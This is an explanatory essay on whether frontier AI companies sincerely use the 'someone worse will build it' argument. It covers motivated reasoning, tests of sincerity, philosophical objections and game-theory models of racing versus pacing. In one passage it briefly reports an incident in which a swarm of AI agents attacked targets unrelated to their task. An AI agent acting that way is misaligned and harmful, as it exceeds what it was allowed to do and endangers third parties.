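# Motivated reasoning and the "better us than them" argument in AI companies' policy positions

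## What the argument claims and how its motives could be tested

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could lead to catastrophe. Their leaders often say they build it anyway because someone less careful would otherwise be ahead. They give governments the same explanation when they discuss rules that would slow them down. The belief is convenient, because acting on it also brings a company revenue and influence. Critics tend to conclude that the leaders are insincere, which the leaders deny.

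A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all qualify in late 2026. The standard rises as models improve, so a developer that stops training new ones no longer qualifies once its rivals pass it. A company therefore loses its place at the frontier through unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or stopping while rivals continue.

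The replacement argument, or "better us than them," is that if a careful developer holds back, a less careful one takes its place, so the careful one should stay in front. People who use it need to believe only that the world is in less danger with the company than without it, and can still think that building AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this comparison openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says the idea behind Anthropic was that its existence would lower the total risk from AI.

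Amodei gives two grounds for this. The first is strictly a replacement argument. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology denies people its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The second is what he calls the race to the top, the idea that a successful, careful company pushes its rivals to adopt safer practices. This works partly through recruitment. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best from first place, but he concedes that being in first place also speeds up the whole field. A company like Anthropic may therefore make its rivals more careful while also making the race faster. Someone has to judge which effect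 is larger, and the people best informed to do so work at the company.

### Companies founded on distrust

Distrust of an existing developer played a part in the founding of at least four companies.

OpenAI came first, in 2015, when Google led the field. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy structure for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Elon Musk, an early funder, has said he backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year.

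Anthropic followed in 2021. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop its GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models (The Singju Post, 2025). He and several colleagues left after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership over the company's direction and its handling of safety.

In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a for-profit competitor to OpenAI, after publicly complaining that OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose. He later sued OpenAI for much the same reason. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts his early contributions to the nonprofit at about $38 million. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until that spring, started Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so that commercial pressure could not steer the work.

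Each founding added another competitor to the race. Musk now says that the creation of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, accelerated a race he had hoped to slow. He runs a rival company and has fought OpenAI in court, so he is not a neutral witness. But Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) similarly says that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies.

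### Where matters stand in December 2026

The heads of the leading companies now ask for limits on every developer, including themselves, while they keep building. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, in a first round of such appeals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that on 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases. He wants what he calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence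 may become relative to people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact on human control. Eleven weeks after the September appeals, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models grew more powerful.

### Four readings

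A company has no mind, so asking whether it is sincere means asking whether the people who set its policy are sincere. An outsider can interpret their use of the replacement argument in four ways.

| Reading | Do the leaders believe the argument? | Did they weigh the evidence fairly? | Is the argument true in their case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere but mistaken | Yes | Yes | No |
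| Motivated reasoning | Yes | No, their wishes tilted the result | Could be either |
| Pretext | No, or they do not act on it | Beside the point | Could be either |

If two rivals each believe the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong, but the error can be honest even after conscientious thought. Musk's own account of OpenAI's founding fits this reading, because in it a sincere plan to counter one dominant company made the race worse.

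Motivated reasoning means reaching a belief partly because one wants it to be true, while experiencing the process as honest inquiry. In rationalization, which is closely related, a person first makes a choice for other reasons, then finds a justification and believes it. An engineer who joins a lab for the salary and the interesting problems, and a year later is quite sure that the lab's presence makes the world safer, may have rationalized. Altman came close to describing this pull in April 2026, when he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (Euronews, 2026). He proposed sharing the technology so broadly that nobody holds the ring.

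A pretext is a reason that a speaker gives in public but does not believe or does not act on. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a charge of this kind in September 2026, when he wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Bores suspects that the companies want less regulation than they profess. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, suspects that they want more of it for selfish ends. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford to follow but startups cannot. Both could be right about different companies or different rules.

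Motivated reasoning can produce a belief that is both sincere and self-serving. A leader's wishes may shape what they come to believe, but they still believe it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes roughly this position on Amodei. He is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself, since Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

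Self-interest can also shape a company's position without biasing anyone's reasoning. Someone who finds the replacement argument unconvincing is less likely to join a lab and more likely to leave one. Investors fund founders who want to build. After some years, most of the staff and leadership will accept the argument, even if each of them reasoned about it well.

Showing that the argument is convenient for AI companies does not refute it, because a convenient belief can still be correct. But if a leader's reasoning is motivated, lawmakers should give less weight to that leader's confidence. It is poor evidence for the argument, because the leader would feel just as sure even if the argument were wrong.

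### Five tests

Five questions help to tell the readings apart:

1. Do the reasons leaders give in private match the ones they give in public?
2. Does the stated belief shift when interests shift and the facts do not?
3. Does the company accept a rule that binds its rivals equally?
4. Does it pay the costs that its argument implies?
5. Does it hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence?

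Private communications are the best way to detect a pretext. If executives invoke safety in public but discuss only market share among themselves, that is hard to explain any other way. Altman's remarks to staff in October 2026 are a small example. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had set out three proposals for developing AI safely. According to a Chinese account of that report by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, he favoured an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea he has argued for publicly since 2023, and added that OpenAI could not give ground in competition. These remarks match his public position, which counts somewhat against pretext, though a talk to a large staff is barely private when it reaches the press within a week. The match is not evidence against motivated reasoning, since someone who has talked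 themselves into a belief will repeat it in private. A mismatch can also mislead, because people adapt their reasons to the listener. An email to an investor about revenue does not prove that safety was never a reason. The available records may also be selective, since emails from OpenAI's founding are public because of a lawsuit, and litigants choose the exhibits that help them.

The question about shifting beliefs tests directly for motivated reasoning, but it is hard to find a case where a company's interests changed and the facts did not. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. He now thinks it makes sense, citing faster progress, driven by AI that helps to build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm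 of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Those facts are new, but Anthropic's interests changed over the same period. In 2023 it was behind OpenAI, and by Karpf's account it is now ahead. A general slowdown suits a leading company better than one trying to catch up. Amodei's change of view is therefore equally consistent with responding to new evidence and with adopting a belief that suits Anthropic. Even when the public facts haven't changed, insiders may have seen something that outsiders have not.

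A universal rule binds every developer able to compete at the frontier, not just one company or those in one jurisdiction. The replacement argument depends on rivals who carry on, so if the rule holds them back too, the argument gives no ground for opposing it, and a company that opposes it anyway needs some other reason. Anthropic seems to do well by this test. It has sent members of Congress a draft bill under which, by 龙's account, the Commerce Department could halt a lab's training or use of AI that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But such support is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it seems. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden some companies more than others, which is the core of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs. A company also risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass, and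 even less when the proposal is vague. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post gives no first threshold, no enforcer and no penalty. A company may also have innocent reasons to oppose a rule, which may be badly drafted or stop at the US border while Chinese developers carry on.

Sacrifices are harder to fake than endorsements. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Amodei adds that the company has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points. These are the companies' own estimates of their sacrifices, and they recover some of what they give up. Amodei says that a reputation for responsible practices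 helps attract staff.

The larger difficulty is that the replacement argument advises against most unilateral restraint, so a sincere believer and a cynic could both run a company that never slows down. A more informative test is whether a company makes the sacrifices the argument requires even while rivals continue, such as stepping aside when a careful rival is closer to the goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project in that position and to help it instead. Brockman once said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a line that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes in arguing for nonprofit control of the company. If that is the goal, OpenAI could keep the promise without giving up anything that matters. Euronews reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's new principles drop the promise. They do include a weaker commitment to work with governments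 and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further.

The last question is whether claims that favour building AI have to meet the same standard of evidence as claims against it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) Amodei faulted some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence, and the same standard should apply to his claims that a pause is infeasible and that Anthropic's record validates its strategy. He also writes that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, which raises the question of whether that change of mind would take more evidence than the decision to build did. Some statements from the labs' own people are evidence against motivated reasoning, since leaders and staff who screened out bad news would not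 volunteer them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

People can apply unequal standards without being biased. A surprising claim deserves more scrutiny than a familiar one, and it is rational to ask for more proof before taking a step that is harder to undo. People who disagree about whether building or pausing is harder to undo will score the same essay differently. The critics who score it also have their own preferences, which could bias their scores.

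## The steps from "someone worse will build it" to opposing regulation

A company may cite the replacement argument as a reason to build AI, or as a reason to oppose a law that would slow it down. Using the argument to oppose a law requires an additional premise, which is easy to leave unstated.

The case for staying at the frontier has five premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
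2. If we step back, a rival takes our place.
3. That rival is less careful than we are.
4. Our presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.
5. Leading gives us influence over safety, both at other companies and in government.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Google would keep training frontier models, so somebody would probably still build the technology. But Google is already training those models, and whether anyone replaced OpenAI would depend on where its researchers, investors' money and customers went next. Some of them might leave the field.

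### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the premises fit together. Suppose there are two developers, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful one leads and 30% if its rival does. If the careful firm stays in the race, it has a 60% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 21%. If it leaves, its rival is certain to lead and the risk is 30%. Staying therefore lowers the risk by nine percentage points.

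That sum leaves out premise 4. A second serious competitor pressures both firms to hurry, which leaves them less time for safety work. If the careful firm's presence adds 10 percentage points to both risks, the total risk from staying is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 40%, or 31%. That is one point higher than the risk from leaving, so the argument fails. Premise 5 can reverse that result. If the careful firm's example also lowers the rival's risk by five points, the total drops to 29% and staying is right again.

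Nobody knows these quantities to within five points, which leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning. A founder who wants to stay in the race can settle on plausible estimates that favour staying.

The example also favours the careful firm by assuming that whoever leads determines the outcome. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, questions this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). One developer's safety efforts may fail where another's succeed, so a second builder can add to the risk from the first. In the extreme case, where both firms build the technology and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%, compared with 30% if only the rival builds it. So the argument works only if the leader can reduce the risk from later developers, for instance by giving them safety methods that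 they then use.

A further assumption is that a firm does nothing useful after it leaves. Carlsmith notes that a company could drop out and keep producing safety research for everyone. If that research cut the rival's risk from 30% to 20%, leaving would beat staying by one percentage point. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, got a similar result from a spreadsheet model of a case that seems to favor racing. The rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who invests fully in safety gives up a 50% chance of being first. Half of that player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player's best move is still to put everything into safety and lose, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace thinks the model is probably not very good, and its result depends on the rival using the research. Defenders of staying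 would add that good safety research needs frontier models, which a firm that drops out no longer has.

### What it takes to oppose a rule

Suppose a legislature proposes a safety rule. To use the replacement argument against it, the careful firm needs a sixth premise, that the rule would slow the firm more than its rivals, and by enough to outweigh the rule's safety benefits.

A universal rule that halved both risks, to 7.5% and 15%, would keep the overall risk at or below 15%, even if the careful firm never led. Without the rule, the overall risk is 21%. A firm that stays in the race only to reduce the risk of catastrophe should accept the rule, even if it expects the rule to ruin its business.

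A rule that binds only the careful firm can instead raise the overall risk. Suppose it halves that firm's own risk to 7.5% but cuts its chance of leading to 20%. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 7.5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25.5%. That is higher than with no rule, so a sincere believer has good reason to oppose the rule.

| Situation | Risk if careful firm leads | Risk if rival leads | Chance that careful firm leads | Overall risk |
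|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm leaves | n/a | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Careful firm stays, no rule | 15% | 30% | 60% | 21% |
| Careful firm stays and speeds up the race | 25% | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| Universal rule, chance of leading unchanged | 7.5% | 15% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Universal rule, careful firm never leads | 7.5% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Rule binds only the careful firm | 7.5% | 30% | 20% | 25.5% |

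Even when a company argues against a one-sided rule, it has to show how much of its lead it would lose, not just that it would lose some. In the example, the rule would make the world safer if the firm kept more than a 40% chance of leading.

The sixth premise can also hold for a rule that binds everyone, if the rule achieves little and falls hardest on the careful firm. A universal rule that cuts both risks by a tenth but leaves the careful firm only a 40% chance of leading gives an overall risk of 21.6%, slightly worse than no rule. But a safety rule should normally fall hardest on careless firms, because a careful one already takes many of the precautions. A company that calls itself the most careful and also expects a safety rule to hurt it most needs to explain why. It may have a good explanation, such as that it would obey while its rivals cheated, or that it is smaller than they are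 and would spend proportionally more on paperwork.

People have used the same premise to argue against criticism as well as laws. Grace summarises a post by the writer Scott Alexander, who worried that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, letting reckless ones build the technology first. He has a point, since criticism that only some companies heed works like a rule that binds only them. But his argument has the odd consequence that the more a company responds to criticism, the stronger its claim that critics should leave it alone.

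### Every developer can say the same

OpenAI and Anthropic can each work through the example with itself as the careful firm. That does not refute the argument, because one of them may well be right. If one firm really is more careful, it lowers the risk by staying, whatever its rival believes.

The objection does show that a firm's own conviction that it is the careful developer gives it little reason to stay. Suppose a firm accepts that it can't tell from the inside whether it is the 15% developer or the 30% one, and gives each an even chance. If it is the careful one, the risk is 21% if it stays and 30% if it leaves. If it is the careless one, the risk is 24% if it stays and 15% if it leaves. Both choices average 22.5%, so staying no longer lowers the expected risk, and if the firm's presence speeds up the race even slightly, leaving is better. For staying to lower the expected risk, the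 firm needs evidence that it is careful which its rival could not equally claim, such as the findings of outside auditors.

### George the chemist

This arithmetic assumes that a company should do whatever makes catastrophe least likely. The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked that kind of reasoning in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). His example is George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

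The first three premises are true here by stipulation, and George badly needs the money. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, would say he should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under that doctrine, another chemist's willingness to develop weapons becomes George's reason to develop them. He has to set aside a conviction he may have built his life around, just because of what somebody else plans to do. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

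Williams doesn't think such reasoning always goes wrong. In his other example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right to say he should. He thinks it might matter that Jim's prisoners are actual people standing in front of him, whereas in other cases the people at risk are hypothetical or in the future. In this respect, an AI developer's situation is closer to George's.

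In other ways George is a poor model for a frontier developer. Hiring him benefits the world because he would work slowly, whereas a developer has to work fast to stay at the frontier. George also wishes nobody did the research. Amodei thinks that not building AI would deny people its benefits, so building it doesn't go against his convictions. Williams's objection is stronger against an employee who wishes nobody would build the technology but joins a lab because somebody will.

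Jonathan Glover defends the consequentialist side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He admits that the excuse also applies to working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else will always be willing to do it. Yet he rejects the popular reply "what if everyone did that?" He argues that once the description of the act includes the fact that somebody else would do it anyway, the question leads back to the same answer. He also rejects absolute prohibitions, because their defenders have not explained how to decide which acts to prohibit.

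Glover's own answer is to count the side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. By refusing on principle, he slightly lowers the standing of such research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works at half speed, he commits himself to years of pretence, and may find it hard to keep that out of the rest of his life. Glover grants that these effects will not always outweigh the reasons to accept, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

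How much a refusal achieves depends on who refuses. Glover remarks that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell refused. The head of a leading AI company is much closer to Russell than to an obscure scientist. If Anthropic shut down because its leaders feared a catastrophe, governments and the staff of other labs would presumably notice. So the replacement argument is weaker for a chief executive than for a junior engineer the company could replace in a month.

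Glover also rules out one quick argument for premise 4. He imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where each of a hundred bowls holds a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit takes enough from anyone to be noticed, but the villagers are left with no lunch. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. Pressure to race looks like a harm of this kind, so a company cannot treat its own contribution as zero just because it is too small to detect.

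Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, warns that people taught to reason this way would rationalize terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. Glover replies in part that a moral view can be correct even if its holders should keep it quiet, but a company that makes the argument to legislators can't use that reply. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use this excuse when they stand to lose something by refusing. That is a reason to check the premises carefully, though it doesn't show that any of them is false.

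### Replaceability

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, discuss the same problem as "replaceability". In the simple version, the good or harm a person does in a job is the difference between what they achieve and what the next candidate would have achieved. If the next candidate is nearly as capable, taking the job makes little difference, whether the work is harmful or useful.

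The simple version overstates how completely people replace one another. A lab with more strong applicants may hire more of them, and a candidate who loses a post at one lab may take one at a rival, so the field grows. The simple version also overstates how completely companies replace one another. If some of a departing firm's staff and money leave the field, the race slows, and the rival's risk falls below the 30% in the worked example.

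Many effective altruists also think that careful people inside a lab can push it towards safer choices. Grace is sceptical, arguing that if superhuman AI would pursue its own unacceptable values, the attitudes of whoever switches it on matter very little. She suspects that people overrate how much it helps to have someone who shares their values do a job, though she adds that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try."

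Some people hold that nobody should ever race to build something that might kill everyone, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, because people are bad at weighing them. Others reply that ordinary prohibitions may no longer apply once others have broken them, and that few people want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while others keep theirs.

### Did slowing down get a fair hearing?

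Grace mainly disputes premise 1. In 2022 she complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion, but had enthusiastically taken on the equally daunting problem of making superhuman AI safe. She says that if they had dismissed technical safety in the same way, there would be no AI safety community.

Grace suggests some motives for this alleged double standard. Some people hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their lives. Some found creating minds too interesting to oppose, and others didn't want to obstruct friends who worked at the labs. She bases this on her own conversations and warns that she has seen only part of a large community. This evidence has little bearing on what executives think, but it suggests that people can find reasons against restraint without owning shares in an AI company.

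Grace argues that the world often chooses not to pursue valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and this restraint didn't require an explicit agreement between countries. These cases refute the idea that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because cloning people would not give a country power over others.

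Grace also doubts that developers are in an arms race at all. In her simplest model of one, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, in which case each player loses ten units. If the other player builds, building loses six units on average and abstaining loses ten. If the other abstains, building loses one on average and abstaining loses nothing. Each player now does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, building is always better when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%. The payoffs are made up, as Grace says, but the model shows that having a rival is not enough to make racing rational.

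Carlsmith makes the same point with two countries. Each expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does, so if the other is rushing, rushing looks better. But if neither rushes, the risk might fall to 10%, and a country that then broke away would add 40 points of risk to get a future it prefers. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Mutual restraint is stable as long as both sides expect it, and a developer who announces that rivals will never hold back makes their restraint less likely. Carlsmith cautions that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless.

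Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Events in autumn 2026 partly tested her guess, when the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace but their models still grew more powerful. The leaders may have been less convinced than they sounded. They could also have been sincere but caught in a stag hunt, with each waiting for a rule that also held back the others.

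### Whether restraint could work

People with no lab to defend have also doubted that restraint is feasible. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, who wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Commercial interest can't explain that view. He also draws a different conclusion from it than the labs do, which is that everyone must be stopped, because restraint by a few companies only buys time.

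Carlsmith thinks a national government could restrain the companies within its borders. He proposes making it illegal to proceed with dangerous AI development until a neutral third party certifies that the developer meets clear safety standards, much as regulators do for aircraft. Competing companies could keep their secrets from one another, and the regulator would not need to build any AI itself. He is still fairly pessimistic about governments doing this. Because the law would bind his employer, his support for it is somewhat better evidence than his doubts about a worldwide halt.

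The first reason for those doubts is that no world body exists that rivals would trust to inspect their most valuable secrets. Governments can watch large data centres, but improvements in algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI that does research might speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also worries that enforcement on that scale would concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground.

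A universal rule can be worth having even if some companies might evade it. In the worked example, suppose the careful firm obeys the rule but its rival might not. The risk is 10.5% if both comply and 25.5% if the rival cheats, because the rule then binds only the careful firm. The rule is better than no rule unless the chance of cheating is above 70%. A company that opposes a universal rule because others would evade it therefore has to argue that evasion is likely, not just possible.

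## Economic models of what happens when one developer slows down

The worked example mostly held the rival's behaviour fixed. A real rival might speed up, slow down or carry on at the same pace, and economists use game theory to work out which. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own.

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets the full prize and the others get less, depending on how hostile the teams are to one another. If it is unsafe, everyone gets nothing. Extra teams and extra hostility can both make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, disaster can also become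 more likely when the teams know more about their own and each other's skill. The teams choose only once, though, so none can respond to a rival that holds back.

### Why a rival might slow down too

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. This supports the worry behind premise 4, that founding another lab makes the race more dangerous.

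When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it races, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A simplified game with invented figures shows how this works. Firms A and B can each rush, go slowly or stay out. Winning safely is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe costs each firm 30. The risk is 40% if the winner rushed and 10% if it went slowly. Firms moving at the same pace have equal chances, but a rushing firm beats a slow one 90% of the time. B's expected payoffs are:

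| B's choice | If A rushes | If A goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | −9 | −5.7 |
| Go slowly | −10.2 | 1.5 |
| Stay out | −12 | −3 |

If A rushes, B's best choice is to rush too, even though B expects to lose 9. B makes this choice without believing that A is less careful. A purely selfish firm can therefore behave exactly as the replacement argument recommends.

Contrary to the replacement argument, if A can commit to going slowly, B's best choice is to go slowly too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get the same result in their model. When one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer pace, its rivals should slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off.

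The result depends on several assumptions. Speed has to come at the expense of safety, so that a firm that slows down also becomes safer and its rivals have less to fear from losing to it. A catastrophe has to hurt every firm, whoever causes it. Rivals have to believe that the firm will keep its commitment and, as Carlsmith cautioned, that the danger is real. In the invented game, B slows down only if it thinks the risk from rushing is above 20%. If B puts the risk at 15%, it expects a payoff of 3.3 from rushing past a slow A and 1.5 from going slowly, so it rushes. A defender of the replacement argument can accept the model and reply that some real rival is as sceptical as B.

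Under these payoffs, both firms have a selfish reason to want a universal rule, which would raise each firm's payoff from −9 to 1.5. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that calls for industry-wide rules need not be acts of public-minded restraint. A company that endorses such a rule shows that it objects to the race, but it may object only because the race hurts the company itself.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

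In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximizing firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to. They published the paper on 24 September, soon after Amodei's call for pacing. Their model has two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

Each firm advances its capability at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, there is a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. That chance may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold.

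A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If two tied firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β a year. If they pace at the threshold instead, profit grows at only g(α − β), but there is no risk.

The value of a profit stream that starts at 1 a year is 1 divided by the discount rate r, plus the hazard, minus the growth rate. So pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing forever at a constant hazard λ is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth more when

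λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. Suppose g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, with time in years. Profits then grow at 20% a year in a race and 10% under pacing, so joint pacing pays both firms more if the hazard is above 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year. If safety research moved faster, at g = 0.8, the cutoff would drop to 0.04. When the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing hazard.

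Preferring joint pacing isn't enough to bring it about, because each firm also has to consider what happens if it slows down and the other does not. A firm in that position gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits, while its rival's progress keeps eroding them at the full rate. That gives a second, higher cutoff. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, it is 0.25 a year, and there are three regions:

| Effective hazard per year | What the firms can sustain |
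|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

The middle region is a stag hunt like Carlsmith's, since both firms would rather pace but neither wants to do it alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, one firm starts slightly ahead, at the safety threshold. It slows down and its rival catches up, as the replacement argument predicts. If the rival then paces too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received if it had never slowed.

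Even where pacing is possible, the leader does not choose it from every starting point. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and still involve a long exposure to disaster.

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else could sustain pacing more easily. AI leaders who say they fear for humanity should therefore be more willing to pace than these firms, if they trust their rivals to do the same.

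Some models give developers less reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a player that suffers the catastrophe whether it wins or loses, so the catastrophe cancels out of its decision and the fear of coming second dominates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger still restrains firms because a leader can remove it, at least for a while, by slowing to the threshold.

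### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis by assuming that a firm deploys a new model after a fixed delay, and that its rival can't see the model until then. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it never closes the gap, and the first firm earns higher profits until disaster strikes. A longer delay makes secret racing more profitable.

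In the example above, with a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard of 0.15, their formula implies that pacing survives only if models stay hidden for less than about 22 months. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about four months. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any delay if it is above the upper one.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) working inside the company. A lab that says it would slow down if it could trust its rivals therefore has a reason to invite inspectors in before any agreement exists. This version of their analysis assumes that an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, which may understate the risk from hidden models.

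### A rival that never stops

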